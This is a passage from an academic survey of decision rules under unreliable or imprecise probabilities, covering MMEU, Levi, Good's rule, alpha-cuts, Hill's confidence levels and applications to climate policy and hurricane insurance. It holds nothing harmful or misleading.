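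Nehring also defends choices that depend on which other options are available, using a version of Pascal's wager with many jealous gods. A secular life is worth −10 if any god exists and 0 if none does. Following a particular faith is worth 9 if its god exists, −11 if another god does, and −1 if there is none. Someone completely ignorant about which god exists has no reason to prefer one faith to another. If she picks one at random from more than 20, her expected utility is below −10 if a god exists and −1 if none does, so she does worse than with a secular life either way. But if only one faith is available, this argument against it no longer applies, so it would be a mistake to carry the verdict over from the larger choice to the smaller one.

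These replies show that Levi does not contradict himself. The tennis case is still somewhat uncomfortable, because someone who wanted Miss Julie to bet on the player could get her to do so by offering her another bet that she will refuse.

Gärdenfors and Sahlin had also objected that Levi's theory could not explain the choices people usually make in Ellsberg's urn problem. Levi answered that people may divide the possible results in different ways when they judge security. If a person divides them by the color drawn, every bet has the same worst result. If she divides them by the 61 possible mixtures of balls, each bet's security level is its lowest expected utility, and she chooses as she would under MMEU. Levi thought that the choice of division was a matter of her values, and that Gärdenfors and Sahlin were wrong to make one division a requirement of reason.

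### Does the rule have to be cautious?

Levi's second step and MMEU are both cautious. Weirich prefers a rule with no cautious step, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952. By this rule, any option that maximizes expected utility under at least one distribution in the agent's set is a rational choice. In the tennis example, Miss Julie may bet either way.

Weirich accounts for caution through the utilities, because he counts everything that follows from a choice as part of its outcome, including the risk the person ran. Suppose Miss Julie dislikes the risk of these bets enough to lower the utility of every result of either bet by d units. If d is below 1, not betting is still not best by any of the distributions. If d is between 1 and 3.2, not betting is best by some of them, so she may decline. If d is above 3.2, it is best by all of them, so she must decline. Under MMEU, by contrast,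 she declines even if she doesn't mind the risk.

Weirich suspects that it may sometimes be rational to be less cautious than MMEU requires, or even to be attracted to risk. Many people's preference for the ambiguous bet when a gain is unlikely could then count as rational. He also points out that unreliable probabilities are only one source of risk. A wide gap between the good and bad results is another, even when the chances are known exactly, and people also care about regret. Gärdenfors and Sahlin would need an extra rule for each of these, and the rules could conflict. Good's rule also extends to imprecise utilities, as when a professor can't say whether an administrative post would be better than her current job.

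Another objection is technical: merging states can change the rule's recommendations, as in the earlier example of the ticket that pays 100 or nothing. Gärdenfors and Sahlin believed it would not. Weirich's remedy is to use only basic outcomes, which is a step toward his own approach.

One might object that Weirich's rule counts risk twice, or that it is circular because the size of a risk depends on the utilities of outcomes that already include the risk. Weirich replies to the first objection that risk is part of what a person gets when she gambles, and to the second that judgments of risk and utility normally settle into an equilibrium. He concedes that outcomes that include risk are hard to evaluate, but accepts this difficulty for the sake of firm foundations. A more practical worry is that the rule gives little guidance until someone fixes d. Miss Julie can justify either bet or neither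 by reporting a suitable dislike of risk, whereas MMEU gives her a definite answer.

In *On the Rationality of Decisions with Unreliable Probabilities*, Birman (2018) starts from a familiar example in which the standard Bayesian method yields no definite choice. Gärdenfors and Sahlin's theory doesn't guarantee a solution either, but he argues that a generalization of it is the best approach available. He also discusses several challenges to it.

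### Choices over time

The 1982 article gives no rule for revising the set of distributions when new evidence arrives. The obvious rule is to keep every distribution and update each by the ordinary rules of probability, but combining this rule with MMEU causes problems in Ellsberg's urn example.

Before the draw, an agent who keeps every possible mixture of black and yellow balls under consideration prefers "black or yellow", whose lowest expected utility is 2/3 of the prize, to "red or yellow", whose lowest is 1/3. If she then learns that the ball is not yellow, her preference reverses. With 30 red balls and b black balls in the urn, the probability of red is now 30/(30 + b), which falls to 1/3 when b is 60, while the probability of black is b/(30 + b), which falls to 0 when b is 0. If she had instead learned that the ball was yellow, she would have been indifferent, because both bets would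 have won. She therefore knows beforehand that neither answer will leave her preferring the bet she prefers now.

If she can choose only after hearing the answer, she expects to end up with "red or yellow" whenever the difference matters. She now values that at 1/3 of the prize's utility, compared with 2/3 if she stays uninformed. She would therefore give up as much as 1/3 of the prize's utility to avoid being told whether the ball is yellow. A strict Bayesian would never give up any utility to avoid such free information, because she can always ignore it.

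A higher threshold makes the problem smaller. If she keeps only mixtures with at least 20 balls of each unknown color, "red or yellow" has a lowest expected utility of 5/9, so she would pay no more than 1/9. She still reverses her preference, because after the news the lowest probability is 3/7 for red and 2/5 for black. She could avoid the loss by committing herself to "black or yellow" in advance, but if nothing holds her to the plan, she will want to break it.

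Elga thinks that no rule for imprecise probabilities handles sequences of choices properly. His example is a pair of bets, one on a hypothesis and one against it, that together guarantee $5. The probability of the hypothesis is imprecise, ranging from 10% to 80%. He takes it as obvious that a perfectly rational agent who knows she will be offered both bets accepts at least one, and he lists Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule among those that can allow her to reject both.

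Elga also considers rules that would prevent this. One rule is that an agent always bets by the midpoint of her range, here 45%, and so values a $100 ticket at exactly $45. But if her evidence is too thin for an exact probability, it is surely too thin for an exact price. Another rule is that her range narrows to fit whatever she does. If she rejects the bet against the hypothesis, her range becomes 60% to 80%, and she then accepts the bet on the hypothesis. But under this rule, someone who puts on a rain poncho would have to become more confident of rain, although her choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

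Miss Julie can do better under MMEU if she looks ahead. If she accepts the first bet, she will accept the second too, because together they guarantee her $5, while the first alone could have an expected loss. If she rejects the first bet, she will also reject the second and gain nothing. Foreseeing this, she accepts the first. Her attitude to the second bet depends on her choice about the first, but this is reasonable because the second offsets the result of a bet she still holds.

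Elga's argument is a stronger objection to Good's rule, which lets a person reject one bet using one distribution and the other bet using a different one. Weirich advises people to keep track of the bets they have already made. That stops them from buying two tickets that together lose money for certain, but it doesn't help with rejected bets, which leave nothing to keep track of. Levi accepted that a person may reject both bets, and denied that they must use the same distribution in both decisions. Elga grants that his argument is no objection to Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule if the rule is meant for people who are not perfectly rational.

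Looking ahead doesn't help with the urn, because it leads her to pay to stay ignorant. In 2009 the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein raised such difficulties against theories of ambiguity aversion. Nehring replied that the argument can be reversed: if avoiding ambiguity is rational, the difficulties over time may be real, and we may have to get used to them.

Nehring's own solution is to give up complete preferences. His agent prefers one bet to another only if it is better under every distribution she keeps. In the urn example, she has no preference between "black or yellow" and "red or yellow", either before or after learning that the ball isn't yellow, so she has no preference to reverse. She can update every distribution without becoming inconsistent. When she has no preference, Nehring wants her choice to be robust, meaning that it takes proper account of each distribution.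 Under his rule, she tosses a coin to choose between two bets she can't compare.

This argument supports taking ambiguity seriously but gives little support to MMEU, which Nehring calls only "semi-rational". He derives a version of MMEU for agents who require their choices to be consistent across different sets of options. Offered a bet on red or a bet on black, the agent in his own theory tosses a coin, whereas most people choose red.

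## Setting the reliability threshold under deep uncertainty

In 1982 Gärdenfors and Sahlin did not explain how to measure a distribution's reliability or how reliable it has to be. In *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, Richard Bradley (2024) warns that insurers, who may face many conflicting models of the same hazard, risk filtering them arbitrarily unless they can say how reliable a model must be. The threshold matters most under deep uncertainty, when people don't know or can't agree on the probabilities, because the choice then often depends on it. Later writers have tried ranking distributions by how well they predicted the data, and tying the threshold to what is at stake.

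### Ranking distributions by their predictions

The likelihood of a distribution is the probability it gave to the observed data. The alpha-cut keeps every distribution whose likelihood is at least α times the highest likelihood. Cattaneo, who complained that ρ has no clear interpretation, helped develop the alpha-cut. Likelihood ranks the distributions, and α sets the threshold, as ρ0 does in Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule. Likelihoods are not probabilities that the distributions are correct and need not add up to 1, so this ranking doesn't by itself lead to the averaging that Levi described.

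As an invented example, suppose Miss Julie may bet on a coin whose chance of heads, p, she doesn't know. The stakes are those of her tennis bets, 30 units to win and 20 to lose, so under MMEU she again accepts only if every chance she keeps is above 0.4. If half of n earlier tosses came up heads, the likelihood of p relative to the best value, 0.5, is

(4p(1 − p))^(n/2)

and she keeps every p for which this is at least α.

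| Heads so far | α | Chances kept | Lowest expected utility | Miss Julie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tosses | any | 0 to 1 | −20 | declines |
| 5 in 10 | 0.15 | 0.22 to 0.78 | −9.0 | declines |
| 50 in 100 | 0.15 | 0.404 to 0.596 | 0.2 | accepts |
| 50 in 100 | 0.05 | 0.379 to 0.621 | −1.0 | declines |

The first three rows show the result one would hope for. The best estimate stays at 0.5 once she has seen some tosses, but more evidence still changes the decision, as Popper's paradox seemed to require. She learns only by discarding possible values for the coin's chance of heads, because tossing the coin does not change that chance.

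The last two rows are less comfortable because the evidence is the same and α alone determines whether she bets. After 100 tosses, she bets only if α is above about 0.13. If heads keep coming up half the time, she needs 94 tosses before she bets at α = 0.15 and 148 at α = 0.05. In large samples, an α of 0.15 gives nearly the usual 95% confidence interval, but a convention for reporting experiments is a weak reason to take a bet.

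### How well does the alpha-cut perform?

In *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the alpha-cut in a simulated betting game. In each round, players saw four tosses of a coin and then bet on heads, bet on tails or abstained. A bet on heads meant buying, at a random price between 0 and 1, a ticket worth 1 if the next toss was heads. A bet on tails meant selling that ticket at the same price. Each test had 1,000 rounds with one coin, and players remembered all its earlier tosses. The coins' chances of heads were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

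The benchmark was a strict Bayesian, "Stan", who began by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. The alpha-cut player, with α set at 0.75, did no better than a player who updated a set of distributions and discarded none. Both matched Stan unless the coin was too lopsided, in which case they earned less. Peden and colleagues concluded that the alpha-cut has problems with representing ambiguity, coherence and performance.

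Their players used a version of Hurwicz's criterion rather than MMEU, weighting an option's highest expected payoff by 3/4 and its lowest by 1/4. This version had done best among such rules in earlier runs of the game. The earnings don't show how MMEU would have done, but I would not expect it to do especially well here, because the game rewards average profit over a thousand small bets and a player who abstains whenever the worst case looks bad earns nothing in those rounds.

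A bigger difference is how the cut is made. In the table above, Miss Julie uses one set of chances for any bet on the coin. The simulated player instead made separate cuts for heads and tails, each time taking its highest probability for that side and keeping everything down to 75% of that figure. Suppose the true chance of heads is 0.9, the price is 0.7, and 8 of the first 9 tosses were heads. Stan puts the chance of heads at about 0.82 and rightly buys the ticket. The simulated player gets a range of 0.74 to 0.98 for heads and 0.69 to 0.92 for tails, which can't both be right, and bets on tails. It would have bet on tails under MMEU too with those ranges. If it had compared likelihoods instead, with the same α, it would have kept chances of heads from about 0.79 to 0.95 and bet on heads under MMEU.

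The separate ranges also expose the player to a sure loss. After 3 heads in 4 tosses, the player's lowest probability is 0.736 for heads and 0.721 for tails. If offered a ticket that pays $1 on heads and another that pays $1 on tails, at 60 cents each, the player buys both, paying $1.20 for a certain return of $1. The player would also buy both under MMEU. A player who keeps a single set can't make this mistake, because the lowest probabilities for heads and tails never add up to more than 1.

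Peden and colleagues prefer Calibration, which in this game bases the range on a confidence interval. With a 50% interval and the same optimistic rule, a Calibration player matched Stan. After 146 heads in 292 tosses, the Calibration player's range for heads is 0.479 to 0.521, compared with 0.469 to 0.625 for their alpha-cut player. A likelihood cut at α = 0.75 gives almost the same range as Calibration, 0.478 to 0.522. Much of their case is therefore against the way their alpha-cut player applies the cut, and Calibration's success is, if anything, mildly encouraging for the likelihood cut.

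Two of their objections carry over. At α = 0.75, a single toss that lands heads eliminates every chance of heads below 0.75, including that of a fair coin, which is a lot to conclude from one toss. A lower α solves this for coins but not in general. At α = 0.15, one draw from a lottery with seven or more tickets rules out that the lottery is fair. The other objection is that someone who discards distributions as evidence arrives may accept a series of bets that together lose money for certain, unless she remembers her earlier bets and takes them into account. A strict Bayesian avoids this loss even if she has forgotten her earlier bets.

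### Letting the stakes set the level

Brian Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, starts from the maxim that the higher the stakes of a decision, the more confidence a belief needs to play a role in it. He replaces the single set of distributions with a nested family of sets, which he calls a confidence ranking. Larger sets correspond to higher confidence, because a person can be surer of a statement that holds for every distribution in a larger set. High confidence therefore corresponds to a low reliability threshold in Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule. A function he calls the cautiousness coefficient assigns a set to each level of stakes, and the person applies MMEU to that set.

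In his main example, an urn holds a million balls, each red or blue. A regional governor knows that between one and 10,000 of them are red. His advisers, who have not been able to count the balls, estimate that at most ten are red. The governor considers two bets.

| Bet | Blue | Red | Value if the chance of red is 0.01 | Value if it is 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | +$10 million | −$1,000 million | −$100,000 | +$9,989,900 |
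| Small | +$10,000 | −$1 million | −$100 | +$9,989.90 |

The small bet has the same terms as the large one, with the stakes divided by a thousand. If the governor applies MMEU to one fixed set, he must therefore accept both or reject both. Hill thinks the governor may reasonably reject the large bet, relying only on what he knows for certain, and accept the small one on his advisers' word. These choices violate Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom of certainty independence, which Hill replaces with a weaker axiom that lowering the stakes may make a bet look better but never worse.

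Miss Julie can use the same idea to choose α. Hill suggests using, say, 90% confidence intervals when little is at stake and 99% intervals when a lot is. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the 90% interval starts at about 0.42 and the 99% interval at about 0.37. She should then take the coin bet for pocket money and refuse it for her savings, even if her utility is linear in money. This also weakens the objection that MMEU is too cautious, since she doesn't have to treat a one-dollar bet like a billion-dollar one.

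In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, Hill (2018) credits Gärdenfors and Sahlin with the first representation of this kind that he knows of, and finds their decision procedure close to his own. He says they lacked a formal account of how the level of confidence depends on the decision. He also argues that varying prices with the stakes in this way doesn't expose anyone to a Dutch book.

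The addition is useful because it separates information from caution, which a single set of distributions combines. In Hill's model, the ranking represents the information and the cautiousness coefficient represents the attitude, and he proves that a person's choices at different stakes determine both once the utility scale is fixed. But the coefficient is still a matter of taste. Hill requires the governor to be at least as demanding about large bets as about small ones, but doesn't specify the sum at which the governor should stop trusting his advisers.

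What counts as one decision also matters. If someone offers the governor the small bet a thousand times on the same ball, and he judges each offer alone, he ends up holding the large bet he would have refused. He can avoid this by counting the bets he already holds as part of the stakes, so that he accepts some offers and then stops. This is sensible, like an insurer limiting its exposure to one storm, but it again requires him to keep track. Hill measures stakes by the worst result an option could have, but he allows other measures, such as the gap between the option's best and worst results or the worst result of any available option. The choice of measure can also change the decision.

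### Climate sensitivity

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, already reports confidence separately from probability. In a seminar talk, *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, Hill (2025) applied his theory to the panel's statements about climate sensitivity, which is roughly how much the planet eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles. The panel's best estimate is 3°C. It has high confidence that sensitivity is "likely" (a probability of at least 66%) between 2.5 and 4°C, and "virtually certain" (at least 99%) to be above 1.5°C. It has only medium confidence that sensitivity is "very likely" (at least 90%) below 5°C.

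Hill interprets these statements as nested sets of probability distributions. The high-confidence set contains every distribution that fits the first two statements, and the medium-confidence set contains only those that also fit the third. Scientists supply the sets, and policy makers choose the confidence level that suits the decision.

The required confidence level can change the decision. At medium confidence, the probability of a sensitivity of 5°C or more is at most 10%. At high confidence it could be as much as 34%, since only 66% has to lie between 2.5 and 4°C. Suppose, with invented figures, that building a sea wall lowers utility by 1 unit and prevents a loss of 5 units that occurs only if sensitivity is at least 5°C. Without the wall, the lowest expected utility is −0.5 at medium confidence and −1.7 at high confidence, compared with −1 with the wall at either level. Under MMEU,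 the government should therefore build the wall only if it requires high confidence.

This is a more promising starting point than most fields have, because the panel has already graded the claims. But it graded separate findings by the quality of the evidence and the agreement among experts, and did not rank whole distributions, so the nested sets are Hill's construction. The high-confidence statements also set no upper limit on sensitivity. If damage keeps rising with temperature, MMEU assigns the whole 34% to the highest value listed, and the case for a policy may then depend on whether the list stops at 6°C or at 10°C.

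### Hurricane insurance

For *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, Roussos, Bradley and Frigg (2021) worked with scientists at a large insurance company on a case with many models and no such official grades. One leading firm predicts how often hurricanes will reach the US coast by averaging 13 models, some of which contradict each other about what drives the storms. The average gives more weight to models that fit past data better, but there are at most 120 years of usable data on hurricane frequency, while British regulators want insurers to become insolvent no more than once in 200 years. Dozens of scoring rules exist for grading the models, and different rules can favor different models. Some underwriters distrust the average enough to multiply it by a safety factor of their own.

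In a simplified example from Roussos and colleagues, an insurer sells one contract that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in a given year. Ten models put the probability between 0.0061 and 0.0092. The minimum premium is the expected payout plus $5,000 for the cost of holding capital. Roussos and colleagues start with the best-scoring model, which gives 0.0070, add the others in order of score, and divide the resulting intervals into three levels of confidence. They judge the stakes moderately high and choose medium confidence, which requires the first five models, whose highest probability is 0.0076.

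| How the insurer sets the probability | Probability used | Minimum premium |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of ten models | 0.0072 | $5,720 |
| Medium confidence, worst case | 0.0076 | $5,760 |
| High confidence, worst case | 0.0091 | $5,910 |
| Average doubled for safety | 0.0144 | $6,440 |

The high-confidence premium follows from their figures, though they don't calculate it. They conclude that doubling the average is unjustified and expensive. It does seem unjustified, since nobody could say why the factor should be two. But calling it expensive depends on trusting the ten models. An underwriter who doubles the average may worry that all ten are wrong in the same direction, and no interval drawn from their outputs accounts for that.

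The example relies on scientific judgment at several points. The modelers doubt the eighth model, which they built for another region, so the insurer moves the boundary between medium and high confidence to keep a decision from depending on that model. Roussos and colleagues suggest ordering the models by their distance from a central one if no scoring rule is trustworthy, although distance may have nothing to do with quality.

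In the hardest cases there is no ranking at all. Some climate scientists hold that today's climate models give a range of outcomes that no one should dismiss, but don't justify any probabilities within it. Roussos and colleagues accept that an insurer in this position who needs high confidence must use a wider probability interval than the models support, in the extreme case from 0 to 1. At that extreme, the rule reduces to maximin. In the hurricane example, the minimum premium would then be $105,000 for a contract that pays at most $100,000, so no one would buy it.

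Even with a ranking, someone must first list the states, assign utilities to the outcomes and decide which distributions are candidates. People often disagree about these things under deep uncertainty, and neither α nor a cautiousness coefficient helps with a storm pattern missing from every model.

### Options that do well enough

In robust satisficing, as Bradley describes it, an option is robust if its expected benefit reaches a required level on every distribution under consideration. This is closely related to MMEU, and he cites Gärdenfors and Sahlin as one of its sources. An option is robust exactly when its lowest expected utility reaches the required level, so if any option is robust, the one chosen by MMEU is too. But a satisficer may choose any robust option, perhaps a cheaper or more familiar one.

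In another version, which Yakov Ben-Haim developed as info-gap theory, the decision maker fixes a goal instead of the set of probabilities, and picks the option that reaches the goal over the widest set. Suppose Miss Julie can choose between the coin bet that wins 30 or loses 20 and a smaller one that wins 12 or loses 6. If she keeps chances of winning from 0.45 to 0.55, the lowest expected utility is 2.5 for the larger bet and 2.1 for the smaller, so she takes the larger bet under MMEU. If her goal is only to avoid an expected loss, she should take the smaller bet, which meets the goal down to a chance of 1/3, while the larger one meets it only down to 0.4. But if she wants an expected gain of at least 2.2, the larger bet is more robust, because it reaches that gain down to a chance of about 0.44 and the smaller one only down to about 0.46.

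The decision maker no longer has to choose a threshold, but her goal now plays much the same role. This is an improvement when the goal comes from outside, as it often does in insurance, because a regulator can defend a limit on the probability of ruin more easily than a value of α. In one of Bradley's examples, an insurer wants to keep the probability of ruin below 0.2% and has three rival estimates of its possible losses. To meet the goal on all three, it must hold about $10 million in capital, whereas a less cautious reinsurer that relies on just one would hold $8 million. The insurer still has to decide whether to count all three estimates, and for that Bradley returns to Hill's confidence levels.
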